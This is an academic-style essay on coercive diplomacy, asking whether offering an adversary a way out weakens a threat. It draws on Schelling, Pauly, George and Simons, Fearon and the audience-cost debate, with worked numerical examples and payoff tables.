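# Does Leaving an Adversary a Way Out Weaken a Coercive Threat?

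## What a coercive threat asks of its target, and what an off-ramp is

In the study of international politics, coercion means trying to change what another party does by threatening to hurt it. States coerce with armies, sanctions and blockades, and library fines and muggings work the same way. Coercion differs from brute force in that the target has to cooperate. A navy can sink a ship without the captain's help, but if it wants the ship to turn round, the captain has to decide to turn it. He will do that only if turning looks better to him than sailing on.

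Two old pieces of military advice bear on how to bring him to that decision, and at first they seem to conflict. One is to leave a surrounded enemy a road to retreat, traditionally called a golden bridge, because men who cannot escape fight hardest. The other is to burn the bridge behind your own army, so that the enemy sees you cannot retreat and believes you will fight. Diplomats and commentators now have a version of this argument about "off-ramps". Some hold that an adversary who cannot give in without ruin will not give in, while others hold that offering him a way out looks weak and reduces the penalty for aggression. A fair part of this disagreement is about words, since "exit" and "off-ramp" each cover several different things.

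### The two halves of a threat

The standard account comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling points out that the warning "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if it carries an unspoken second half, "And if you stop I won't." If the gunman is going to fire whatever happens, the other man has no reason to stand still, and perhaps a reason to charge. A coercive threat therefore has to give its target a choice between two different outcomes.

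A coercive threat is a threat to impose a cost unless the target does, or refrains from, something. Coercive assurance is the accompanying pledge, spoken or implied, that the target will escape the punishment if it complies. In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) distinguishes assurance from rewards and from general goodwill. A reward adds a benefit, whereas assurance concerns only whether the threatened punishment is carried out. Lifting sanctions after a target complies therefore ends a punishment, although scholars often classify it as a reward. Goodwill is different again, because a state that promises its neighbour neutrality wants the neighbour to believe that it means no harm. A coercer does mean harm, and it needs the target to believe this and to believe that the harm depends on what the target does next.

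Pauly gives a 2003 example of a threat with this half missing. When a senior Bush administration official was asked what Washington wanted Iran to learn from the invasion of Iraq, the official replied, "Take a number." That may have frightened Tehran, but the official did not say what Iran could do to avoid being invaded too.

Threat credibility is the target's estimate of how likely punishment is if it defies the threat. It differs from resolve, which is a party's willingness to stand firm in a dispute despite the harm to itself. Targets and threateners both have resolve. Schelling illustrates the difference with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who walks unmolested past the London police with explosives in his pocket. The chemist explains that the explosives by themselves don't protect him. The police leave him alone because they believe he would set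 them off, and he would be just as safe if they were wrong.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), describe a rational target as weighing how likely the threatener is to follow through if the target resists, and how likely it is to hold back if the target complies. By holding back, they mean making no further demands. Pauly is concerned with a more immediate risk, that the threatener will carry out the threatened punishment even if the target complies. Targets often have both fears, but they can have one without the other. For example, a government might trust that complying will prevent bombing this month and still expect a new ultimatum next year.

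The second belief is harder to create with some kinds of threat than with others. Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an act, while compellence, a term Schelling coined, uses one to make a target stop, undo or give up something. If the gunman orders the other man to move back a mile instead of forbidding another step, he has to set a deadline, because otherwise the man can always put off obeying. The deadline must leave enough time to obey, or the man cannot save himself by obeying. The gunman also has to specify how far back the man must go, which he didn't have to do with "stop where you are".

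The assurance loses the most credibility. Each minute the man stands still without being shot confirms that standing still is safe. A man who walks back a mile has no such evidence that the gunman won't demand a second mile, and Schelling thinks little short of a long record of keeping one's word can supply it. In "The Diplomacy of Violence," the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, he adds that the victim may need to hear what the threatener does *not* want as well as what it does.

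Compellence also tends to begin with the punishment under way, since starting to hurt someone is often the only convincing way to commit to it. In June 1945, after French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies and gave way. Truman's assurance was a promise to end the cutoff, whereas a deterrer only has to continue withholding punishment.

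### Three things that go by the name of off-ramp

"Off-ramp" is a loose term for anything that makes compliance safer for the target or reduces what the target loses by complying.

Suppose a guard tells a trespasser to get off the land or be shot, and the trespasser stays. He might fear that the guard will shoot him in the back as he leaves, he might fear that the friends watching him will mock him for leaving, or he might need the land, say because his sheep have no other water. A guard who wants him gone without bloodshed has a different remedy in each case. If the trespasser fears being shot as he leaves, the guard can point the gun at the ground while he walks away, which is an assurance. If he fears mockery, the guard can announce that a storm is coming and everyone had better go home. This is a face-saving cover, a way of presenting compliance that makes it less politically damaging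 without changing what the target gives up. If he needs the water, the guard can let him keep the strip along the stream, which is a concession because it reduces the demand.

Mixing these up leads to bad advice. Pauly notes that a target may refuse a demand for regime change simply because the demand is too large, and no amount of assurance will fix that ("Targets do not commit suicide for fear of death"). He also points out that a side payment, much like a concession, makes the bargain more attractive but does nothing about a target's suspicion that it will be punished anyway.

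The three also differ in what the threatener gives up. A threatener that wants only what it has demanded loses nothing by giving an assurance that it will stop there. If it offers a cover, it gives up the pleasure, and perhaps the domestic credit, of a visible victory, and if it offers a concession, it gives up part of the stake. So the complaint that off-ramps reward aggression has real force against concessions but much less against assurances, since a target that receives only an assurance gains nothing it lacked before the quarrel. Whether a promise is a concession or an assurance can depend on what the threatener had demanded. A pledge to leave a government in power is a concession if the threatener had been demanding that government's removal, and an assurance if the target merely feared it.

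### Whose exit?

The advice to leave an adversary a golden bridge is about the adversary's exit, while the advice to burn bridges is about one's own, so the two mostly don't contradict each other. Most of the old writers who gave one piece of advice also gave the other.

Sun Tzu's *Art of War*, the classical Chinese treatise, tells a general who has surrounded an army to leave it an outlet and to avoid pressing a desperate foe too hard. Tu Mu, a ninth-century poet and official, explains in his commentary that the purpose is to make the enemy believe in a road to safety, so that he does not fight with the courage of despair. Tu Mu does not intend this as mercy, and adds, "After that, you may crush him." He also warns that a surrounded general who thinks only of getting away invites the enemy to pursue and destroy him, and would do better to encourage his men and counter-attack. The traditional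 commentaries also tell of Huan Hsuan, a rebel who went into a river battle in 404 with a light boat tied to the side of his war-junk in case he lost. His soldiers lost all will to fight, and a much smaller loyalist force routed them.

Machiavelli writes in *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius* (book 3, chapter 12) that ancient commanders often opened an escape route to the enemy that they could have closed, and closed one to their own soldiers that they could have left open. In one of his Roman examples, a party of Veientes broke into a Roman camp, and the commander Manlius blocked every way out. The trapped men fought so furiously that they killed him, and they might have destroyed the rest of his force if a tribune had not opened a path. Once they had a way out, they thought more of running than of fighting.

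Machiavelli then extends the idea from leaving a road open to making promises, which Sun Tzu's line about the outlet does not do. He says a captain attacking a town should offer pardon to defenders who fear punishment, and tell those who fear for their liberty that he is after only a few ambitious men. Once inside the city of Veii, Camillus ordered his troops to harm nobody who was unarmed and made sure the inhabitants heard the order. They threw down their weapons. This is coercive assurance, though Machiavelli does not use the term. The same reasoning underlies his remark that a town is harder to take after a rebellion than it was the first time, because rebels expect punishment and so have less to gain by opening the gates.

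Like Tu Mu, he accepts that such promises may be false. He says that people who badly want peace ignore the trap behind a generous promise, and that a great many cities have lost their freedom this way. A commander who will never face the same enemy again may get away with a false promise. Making one is a worse plan for a government that expects to keep making threats, if Cebul and colleagues are right that targets judge an assurance partly by what happened to earlier targets who complied.

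Schelling gives the example of the Greek soldier Xenophon, who drew up his men with their backs to an impassable ravine when he faced an attack he had not sought, but left the defenders a way to escape when he had to storm a hill. Schelling reads this as a rule that a commander should give up his own last chance to withdraw when he wants to deter, and leave the enemy that chance when he has to advance.

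Xenophon's original account is less tidy. In Carleton Brownson's translation of the *Anabasis*, Xenophon tells the troops that he would rather attack with half as many men than retreat with twice as many. He is urging them to cross the ravine and attack, so it can hardly be impassable, and he isn't using it to deter anyone. In another English version, he wants everything to look "smooth and passable to the enemy", while his own side can be grateful for ground that teaches "that except in victory we have no deliverance". The distinction between the two exits still holds, but the closed one is meant for a different audience. Xenophon is talking to his own soldiers about their own nerve, and Machiavelli's captains likewise shut roads to make their men stubborn.

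Schelling argues that burning the bridge behind you works mainly by changing the enemy's calculations. An enemy who thinks you would retreat if he kept coming, and who can see the bridge you would use, may well keep coming. Once you burn it, he has to decide what to do about an opponent who can only stand and fight. Schelling connects this with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Before many accidents, there is a period when one party can still prevent the collision and the other no longer can. The strategist aims to be the party that can't, so that the adversary has to make the awful decision. This works only if the adversary is able to stop. If he has no way out either, burning the bridge only makes the collision certain.

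Offering a way out and making a threat credible can still conflict, because each can change what the target believes about the other. A gap in a siege line reveals little about the besiegers' resolve, but an offer made in negotiations can reveal a good deal. A target that receives an assurance, a cover or a concession may wonder why the threatener is so anxious to settle, and may lower its estimate of the threatener's resolve. Pauly accepts that reassuring gestures can look irresolute. Steps that harden a threat can also make the promise to stop less believable, a trade-off Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. A threatener can therefore open the target's exit and close its own (tying its hands, in the usual phrase) without contradiction, up to the point where the target infers something about one exit from what the threatener does to the other.

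### When compliance pays

Pauly draws coercion as a decision tree. In the conventional version, the target of a threat concedes or defies, and the threatener decides whether to punish only if the target defies. Pauly adds the missing branch, in which the threatener can also punish or refrain after a concession, and the target knows this. The formula below simplifies that tree, and the notation is not Pauly's.

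Let p be the chance of punishment after defiance and q the chance of punishment after compliance, both as the target sees them. Let C be the cost of the punishment, V the value of the stake, and H the political cost of yielding. Defiance costs the target p × C on average. Compliance costs it the stake, the humiliation and whatever risk of punishment is left over, which comes to V + H + (q × C). The target complies when compliance is no more expensive than defiance, that is, when

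(p − q) × C ≥ V + H

The left side is the pain that compliance avoids. It depends on the gap between p and q, so a threat can be entirely believable and still give the target no reason to comply. Schelling mentions in a footnote that the vague prospect of his anger sometimes made an impression on one of his children, until another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." When p equals q, the left side is zero no matter how large C is.

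A concession lowers V and a face-saving cover lowers H, both on the right side. An assurance lowers q, on the left.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that C = 100, V = 40 and H = 20, with p = 0.7 and q = 0.2. By complying, the target would avoid 50 units of expected pain but lose 60, so it defies. The table shows the effect of changes the threatener could make.

| What the threatener does | p | q | V | H | Pain avoided | Price of yielding | Result |
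|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.7 | 0.2 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 60 | Defies |
| Offers a face-saving cover | 0.7 | 0.2 | 40 | 5 | 50 | 45 | Complies |
| Offers the same cover, but looks weaker for it | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40 | 5 | 40 | 45 | Defies |
| Gives a better assurance | 0.7 | 0.1 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 60 | Just complies |
| Makes a smaller demand | 0.7 | 0.2 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50 | Just complies |
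| Hardens the threat, with the assurance intact | 0.9 | 0.2 | 40 | 20 | 70 | 60 | Complies |
| Hardens the threat, at the assurance's expense | 0.9 | 0.45 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 60 | Defies |

The cover works as long as p stays at 0.65 or above. If the target takes the offer as a sign of weakness and p falls below 0.65, the critics of off-ramps are right and the offer has failed. In the last row, by contrast, the threatener has raised p from 0.7 to 0.9, but q has risen by more, so the target has less reason to comply than it had at the start (45 against the original 50).

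The model is crude in important ways. It treats punishment as equally harmful on both branches. It also assumes that a defiant target keeps the whole stake even after being punished, which is reasonable for sanctions but wrong for an invasion that seizes the disputed province. It assumes that governments judge risky choices by their average outcome, and it leaves out the further demands that worry Cebul and colleagues, except where those demands end in punishment.

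Still, the formula narrows the disagreement. Supporters of off-ramps and supporters of firmness can accept the same inequality and every starting value in the table, but differ over how far p falls when a threatener offers a way out and how far q rises when it hardens its threat. With these numbers, the cover works if it lowers p by no more than 0.05, and raising p to 0.9 works only if q stays at or below 0.3. Both changes depend on how real targets interpret offers and threats, so their size can't be worked out from the formula.

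## The case for leaving an adversary a way out

President Kennedy (1963) argued in *American University Commencement*, a speech given on 10 June 1963, about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, that nuclear powers must avert confrontations that bring an adversary to "a choice of either a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war." Doing otherwise, he said, would be evidence of a bankrupt policy or of a collective death-wish. He made this advice subject to defending America's own vital interests. The advice was also about averting such confrontations, which a government mostly does before a crisis, while it is still deciding what to demand.

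William Ury, an American adviser on negotiation, gives similar advice to people dealing with angry bosses and stubborn spouses. Ury (1993), in *Getting Past No*, sets out five steps. The fourth is the golden bridge, which Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Revisiting Ury's Golden Bridge in an Age of Hyper-Polarisation* (2025) describes as drawing the other side in the direction you want it to move. Ury thinks a refusal usually has a good reason. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, he gives the four most common: the proposal wasn't the other side's idea, it leaves some interest unmet, accepting it would mean losing face, or it asks for too much too fast. The fifth step adds pressure. The aim, according to Changing Minds' *Getting Past No*, a review of the book, is to bring opponents "to their senses, not to their knees," and you make it hard for them to say no by showing them what you will do if there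 is no agreement.

The political scientist Alexander George gives the fullest version of this case for states. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George and Simons compare seven cases in which the United States used threats to try to make an opponent stop or undo something. George avoided Schelling's word "compellence", partly because he thought it suggested relying on threats alone. In his scheme, a government must decide what to demand, how much urgency to create, what punishment to threaten and whether to offer an incentive as well. The incentive can be anything from a seemingly trivial face-saving gesture to a substantial concession, and George thought it could sometimes achieve what threats alone could not.

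George and Simons count two of the seven attempts as clear successes, over Laos in 1961–62 and over Cuba in 1962, and in both the United States offered substantial inducements. It had no clear success in four cases where it offered less: little or nothing to Iraq in 1990–91, Libya in 1986 or the Sandinista government of Nicaragua, and only a modest inducement to Japan in 1941. The pattern fits the case for exits, but seven cases are weak evidence, and the two successes had a lot else in common. Kennedy was president and Khrushchev led the Soviet Union during both. They were also the only cases that met all four of the conditions George and Simons think matter most: the opponent believed that Washington cared more about the outcome, that time was short and that escalation would be unacceptable, and the terms of settlement were clear. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, adds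 that George looked only at crises in which leaders had chosen this strategy, so the comparison can miss the effect of whatever made them choose it.

Levy also gives an uncomfortable example of the method working. Between the Rhineland crisis and the invasion of Poland, Hitler kept each demand limited and specific so that Britain and France would have less reason to resist it, and he sometimes promised that it would be his last. They could always see an easy way to avoid war, and they took it until Poland. Making it easy to yield is evidently effective, including for aggressors.

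### Why a cornered target fights

A threat does not work on someone who expects the worst whatever they do. Pauly illustrates this with the fool in *King Lear*, who complains that he is whipped for telling the truth, for lying and sometimes for keeping quiet. Since nothing he says will spare him, he says what he likes. In the earlier inequality, p equals q for the fool, so a harsher threat would not change what he says.

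A state with no way out may act rather than wait. George and Simons list among the risks of an ultimatum that the opponent will fully believe it and start the war himself, which is how they interpret Japan's decision in 1941. In 1957 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, compared nuclear strategy to chess, where the game ends at checkmate and the king is never taken. Pauly objects that a cornered state, unlike a checkmated king, can still act.

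A target that is certain it will be punished even if it complies needs an assurance that it won't be. George and Simons add that it may want the terms of settlement stated precisely, in case the threatener later interprets them broadly or makes further demands. Few targets are that certain, however. If a target puts the chance of punishment at 0.9 if it defies and 0.6 if it complies, and the punishment would inflict 100 units of pain, complying spares it an expected 30 units. The argument therefore applies to varying degrees, and a target may yield to a small demand while still doubting the assurance.

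A government can also have good reasons to yield while its leader has none. In *War and Punishment*, the political scientist Goemans compares how willing leaders are to back out of a losing war. He expects democratic leaders to get out quickly to appease the public, and autocrats to do the same so that their enemies at home don't overthrow them. The dangerous cases are mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power and a large part of the population has no access to it. If such a leader would lose everything even in a modest defeat, a disastrous one would be no worse for him, so he may as well keep fighting in the hope that the war turns in his favor. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, a phrase that George Downs and David Rocke applied to war in the 1990s.

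Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader who is losing a war values staying in office at 100, a safe retirement at 40, and prison or death at 0. If he fights on, he has a 10% chance of winning and keeping his job. If he yields, he has a 5% chance of keeping it. In either case, he faces prison or death if he loses office. Fighting is therefore worth 10 to him and yielding is worth 5, so he fights, even though there is a 90% chance that his country will end up with a worse defeat than if he had yielded.

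If the threatener offers him a safe retirement that he must take at once, yielding is worth 40 and fighting is still worth 10, so he yields. But if he believes the offer will still stand after he loses, fighting gives him a 10% chance of 100 and a 90% chance of 40, which averages 46, so he fights.

| What the leader believes | Value of yielding now | Value of fighting on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
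| He will get no safe retirement | 5 | 10 | Fights |
| He will get one only if he yields now | 40 | 10 | Yields |
| He will get one whenever he yields | 40 | 46 | Fights |

If the offer never expires, the leader can gamble on resisting and still accept it if he loses. With these numbers, he yields if he thinks the offer has less than a five-in-six chance of surviving his defeat, so the threatener doesn't need to make its expiry certain. Real leaders may need more persuading, because people who face a sure loss tend to take risks that they would refuse if they stood to gain. Levy uses this finding from prospect theory, a theory of decision-making, to explain why targets that see themselves as losing are harder to coerce.

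This leader needs a way out that keeps him personally safe, perhaps exile, which Krcmaric, in *I'll Be Back?*, calls "essentially a golden parachute". Better terms for his country do little for him unless they also improve his own prospects. Prorok (2013) argues that in civil wars the leaders who gamble are those whom followers and opponents hold responsible for the war, because they are more likely to suffer for a poor result. If she is right, a successor who had no part in starting the war should find it easier to settle.

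Leaders don't always fall after a defeat, though. The Cato Institute's *Why Putin May Endure* cites Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser, who lost disastrously to Israel in 1967 and was still in office when he died three years later. Whether a leader gambles depends on what he expects defeat to bring. A frightened leader may expect worse than history warrants, but one who thinks he can survive as Nasser did has less reason to gamble and less need of a guarantee.

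Humiliation can make a small demand hard to accept. In the earlier example, complying spared the target 50 units of expected pain. Suppose what the threatener wants is worth only 5 to the target, but the target would lose 55 units of standing by giving it up in public. The target defies, and shrinking the demand doesn't help because the loss of standing alone exceeds 50. The threatener has to reduce H, the political harm of yielding, by giving the target a cover story.

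George and Simons think that Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait in January 1991 at least partly because he saw leaving as humiliating and politically damaging. They admit that they lack the evidence about his thinking to be sure. Kuwait was also a lot to give up, so the case can't separate the effect of his pride from that of Kuwait's value. In *The Consequences of Humiliation*, the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart argues that states that have suffered a national humiliation are more likely to use force afterwards, sometimes against weaker countries that had nothing to do with it. That gives a threatener a reason to care how its victory looks, and French President Emmanuel Macron raised a similar worry in 2022 when he argued against humiliating Russia. Barnhart's argument bears less directly on whether a target facing humiliation will yield in the first place.

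A face-saving cover probably works best when the target can present it as its own idea, so Ury tells negotiators to involve the other side in drafting the agreement. A generous public offer can instead make it harder for the target to accept. In April 1965, President Johnson offered North Vietnam development aid in a speech at Johns Hopkins University, and he said privately that Ho Chi Minh would not be able to resist. George and Simons think Hanoi would have seen the offer as a public bribe to abandon the Viet Cong, its allies in the South. If so, the offer made it politically harder for Hanoi to say yes, and a larger one might have made it harder still.

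### How large an exit, and how long to keep it open

A government that knows why trapped targets fight must still decide how much to offer one. The most generous carrots in George's range are terms that favour the opponent and do little more than let the *threatener* save face. His rule of thumb is that a government should demand only what its own vital interests require and leave the opponent's vital interests alone. This is sensible advice, but it is little help when the two sets of interests overlap.

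Defenders of exits can rightly reply that the size of the exit needed depends on why the target is resisting, since a threatener can calm a fear of punishment or mockery without giving up any of its demand. But the threatener will find these fears hard to tell apart, and a target that only wants better terms has good reason to claim that it is frightened or that its honour is at stake.

People who recommend leaving an adversary a way out disagree about when to offer it. Ury recommends offering it first and applying pressure only if that fails. Kennedy did something similar in the Laos crisis, beginning with signals that the United States would accept a neutral Laos. The communist governments rejected the American proposal, and their allies in Laos launched a major new offensive. Kennedy then added occasional threats of intervention, at one point ordering American "civilian advisers" in the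 country to put on their uniforms, and eventually got a cease-fire and an international conference. In the Cuban crisis eighteen months later, he made threats first and left concessions until last, and George and Simons wonder whether he had learned this from Laos.

Levy sees no evidence that any one sequence is best in all circumstances. Zartman's idea of a "ripe moment", in *Negotiation and Conflict Management* (2007), is a partial guide. Such a moment requires both sides to be stuck in a stalemate that hurts them and to believe that a negotiated way out exists. On this account, a target that isn't yet hurting is likely to leave an exit unused, and the parties stay stuck if they are hurting but have no exit. This would explain the first response to Kennedy's offer over Laos, since the communist side was advancing at the time. But a government in a crisis can't easily tell whether its opponent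 is hurting enough, and the opponent will try to hide it.

The objection that worries soldiers most is that a target allowed to withdraw can recover and come back. A target can also use an exit to reduce the pressure without fully withdrawing. In the months before the Gulf War, the Bush administration feared that Saddam would announce a partial or conditional withdrawal from Kuwait, which journalists called its "nightmare scenario". He could then have kept some of his gains while the coalition argued about whether to fight over them.

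One reply is to put a time limit on the exit. The losing leader's gamble shows why this can work, since he takes the safe retirement only if he expects to lose it by waiting. A time limit also gives the target less time to rest and rearm while pretending to negotiate. But the target has to believe that the threatener will withdraw the offer, and a threatener desperate for a settlement may not be able to convince it. George and Simons also warn that urgency may push a desperate or committed opponent into starting a war, so the time limit has to leave the target long enough to see that the exit is real.

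The other common reply is to open the exit in stages, each conditional on a step that the threatener can check. Kennedy agreed to take part in the Laos conference only once the cease-fire had taken effect, and he promised to withdraw the American military mission if the communist governments reciprocated. In his 1963 speech, he made a similar offer that the United States would hold no nuclear tests in the atmosphere so long as other states held none. Kennedy conceded that no treaty could give absolute security against deception and evasion, but he thought that an enforceable treaty which served both sides' interests would still be much safer than an uncontrolled arms race. Similarly, an exit that the target might abuse can still be better than the fight it would otherwise put up.

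Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, likewise recommends small, reciprocal steps to guard against deception, and adds that an inducement should not shift the balance of power between the two sides. If a state expects a deal to leave it weaker and less able to resist the next demand, it is more likely to stand firm now. His example of a staged bargain, the 1994 Agreed Framework, failed. North Korea was to stop producing plutonium for weapons, and the United States was to provide light-water reactors, which are harder to use for that purpose. Some people blame the failure on America's slow progress with the reactors, but Pauly notes that North Korea cheated anyway. Stages limit how much either side loses if the other cheats, but they don't remove the temptation to cheat. They also do little for a leader who fears for his life, because leaving office can't be divided into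 small, verifiable steps.

Even the Laos settlement, one of George's two clear successes, gives the regrouping objection some support. George and Simons explain that in 1961 North Vietnam could accept Kennedy's modest aims in Laos because this preserved its favourable position for the larger contest in South Vietnam. By 1965 Hanoi believed it was close to winning that contest, and American threats and offers did not change its position.

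## The case for closing exits

A government may gain by closing off its own way out, whatever it does about its opponent's. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that this idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding work of game theory. He then saw it at work repeatedly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations, and set it out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). The essay's central paradox is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

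Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. If the buyer says he won't go above $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he really would refuse. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house has to accept that price.

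The buyer's bet can go wrong. The seller can look for the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the buyer needs a partner the seller can't reach. The seller may also have made his own bet, at $19,000, and then there is no sale even though both of them wanted one.

Negotiators rarely bet money on holding firm, but they can stake their reputations on it. A union leader can persuade his members that only an incompetent would settle for much less than $2, and can then truthfully tell management that he would lose his job if he accepted $1.60. This works only in public, because he would lose nothing by giving way in secret, and management would know that.

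Schelling thinks Berlin shows both a closed exit and an open one. The 7,000 or so American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but he says bluntly that they could die, and Washington could not have ignored their deaths. The Western commitment to the city as a whole was much vaguer, and when the Wall went up in 1961, the Western governments decided they had no obligation to knock it down. Schelling suspects the Soviets had expected this. He adds that there might have been no wall if the West had somehow obliged itself to use force against one, though if it had gone up anyway, the West would have had to start a fight over it.

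### The race to commit

The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists yours first and your rival's second.

| | Rival swerves | Rival drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **You drive on** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Each driver wants to drive on if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will drive on. Either outcome in which just one driver swerves is therefore stable, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other. Your best choice depends on what you think your rival will do. With these payoffs, swerving is the better choice if you think there is more than a 10% chance that he will drive on.

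Now suppose you throw your steering wheel out of the window. Only the bottom row of the table is left. Your rival gets −10 if he swerves and −100 if he doesn't, so he swerves. You get 10 because you can no longer swerve. Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who described this trick in *On Escalation* (1965), pointed out that it fails if the other driver isn't looking or has thrown out his wheel too.

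The economist Vincent Crawford built a formal theory around the second problem in 1982. *On the Limits of Disagreement* (Dutta, 2010) describes his set-up, in which two bargainers simultaneously decide whether to attempt a commitment, without knowing whether it will succeed. Suppose each driver tries to remove his steering wheel, and each succeeds with probability one half, independently. A quarter of the time both succeed, and they collide. Half the time only one succeeds, and the other driver swerves. In the remaining quarter both still have their wheels, and we can assume both swerve. Each driver's average payoff is −25.

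The race to commit is itself a game of chicken, played one step earlier. A driver who knows that his rival will try to commit does better to leave his own wheel alone, because he then loses 10 half the time, for an average of −5. If he expects his rival not to try, he does better to try it himself, for an average gain of 5.

Less reliable commitments collide less often, but some risk can remain. According to Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Crawford showed that when backing down is unlikely to carry a large penalty, every equilibrium of his model involves some risk of disagreement. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change on its own.) The drivers are much simpler than Crawford's bargainers, but they show how this can happen. If each attempt to commit works only one time in twenty, both will succeed only one time in 400. Against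 a rival who is trying, a driver loses 0.25 on average by trying and 0.5 by not trying. Trying is also better against a rival who isn't, so both drivers try, and a small chance of a crash remains.

Two governments that have committed themselves to incompatible positions usually have more time than two drivers in a game of chicken. Schelling notes that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would like to undo the commitment to carry it out. But different ways of undoing it favour different sides, so the two sides may not agree on one.

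The theory also gives a reason not to push an opponent too hard. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models Schelling's idea with bargainers whose penalty for backing down grows with the size of the concession. Say Ann and Bob are dividing $100, and Ann has announced that she won't accept less than $60. Each dollar she accepts below that causes her embarrassment equivalent to losing another 40 cents. If Bob leaves her $40, the embarrassment takes away $8, and she is still $32 better off than with no deal. If he leaves her $10, it takes away $20, so she would be $10 worse off than with no deal and refuses. Because asking for too much gives an opponent reason to stick to its commitment, a threatener that closes its own exit can still have good reason to keep its demand small.

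### Tying hands and sinking costs

Governments usually can't make it impossible to back down. A president who has threatened an air strike can still call it off, so he needs to make calling it off damaging to himself. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader ties his hands by doing something that will harm him only if he later backs down. He sinks costs by using resources at the start that he can't recover whatever happens, for example by mobilizing troops. Leaders typically tie their hands through audience costs, the damage they suffer at home for breaking a public threat or promise.

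In an invented example, two leaders, one resolved and one unresolved, face a target that has just defied them. A quiet retreat is worth 0 to either leader. Fighting is worth 10 to the resolved leader and −30 to the unresolved one.

| Signal sent earlier | Resolved leader fights | Resolved leader backs down | Unresolved leader fights | Unresolved leader backs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
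| Mobilization costing 20 | −10 | −20 | −50 | −20 |
| Public threat, audience cost of 20 | 10 | −20 | −30 | −20 |
| Public threat, audience cost of 40 | 10 | −40 | −30 | −40 |

Mobilizing takes 20 from every payoff, so it doesn't change what either leader does next. The target can learn from it only because an unresolved leader is less willing to give up 20 in a dispute he would abandon if the target stood firm.

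A leader who threatens publicly incurs an audience cost only if the target resists and he backs down. Suppose that cost is 20, and the target's surrender is worth 50 to a leader who is unwilling to fight. He will bluff only if he thinks the target is more than two-sevenths likely to give in. Because he otherwise stays quiet, the target has some reason to take a public threat seriously.

When the audience cost reaches 40, the unresolved leader would rather fight (−30) than face his voters (−40). His threat is now credible, although he did not want to fight when he made it. Political scientists call this lock-in. It is the closest equivalent of the missing steering wheel and has the same drawback, since a leader who has misjudged the target will now fight a war he didn't want.

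In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. He had suggested in a 1994 article that democratic leaders are best able to tie their hands, because voters can punish a leader more easily than an autocrat's subjects can. According to *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu 2008), he thought this might partly explain why democracies almost never fight one another.

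Real military preparations don't fit neatly into Fearon's two categories. Moving an army to the border costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the odds of winning, which makes fighting more attractive to the side that moved it. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev argues that such threats can make war less likely than other coercive instruments do. But he also finds that they are expensive, and a leader facing the expense may decide that it would be easier to fight. He warns against spending too little on them, because gunboats rarely impress anyone unless they could affect the outcome of a battle. Schelling's Berlin garrison, which could do little except die, is hard to reconcile with this claim.

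### Do audience costs exist?

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), searched crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence that audience costs had operated. They concluded that leaders think it unwise to make unambiguous threats, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Voters may also resent a national humiliation whether or not anyone made a threat beforehand. And an authoritarian target may not understand that a public threat makes it hard for a democratic leader to back down, in which case the commitment does no good. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises in *Audience Costs* (2012) and was similarly sceptical.

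In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser used a data set of actual compellent threats and found that democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other states. Several earlier studies had reported a democratic advantage, but Downes and Sechser showed that the data sets behind this finding contained few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind.

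One reply is that if voters punish empty threats severely, leaders will avoid making them, and historians will find little punishment to observe. Kenneth Schultz made this point in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001), well before the sceptics published. It is a good reason not to conclude that audience costs are imaginary, and survey experiments by Michael Tomz have found that people disapprove of a leader who makes a threat and then abandons it. But Schultz's argument gives less support to the claim that leaders rely on these costs in a crisis. If leaders are careful to keep their threats vague, as Snyder and Borghard found, they are mostly avoiding a commitment to carry them out.

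Jessica Weeks has argued that some autocrats, such as those whose opponents at home are organized enough to challenge them, face audience costs as high as a democrat's. If so, the lack of a democratic advantage counts against Fearon's claim about democracies, but audience costs could still be real.

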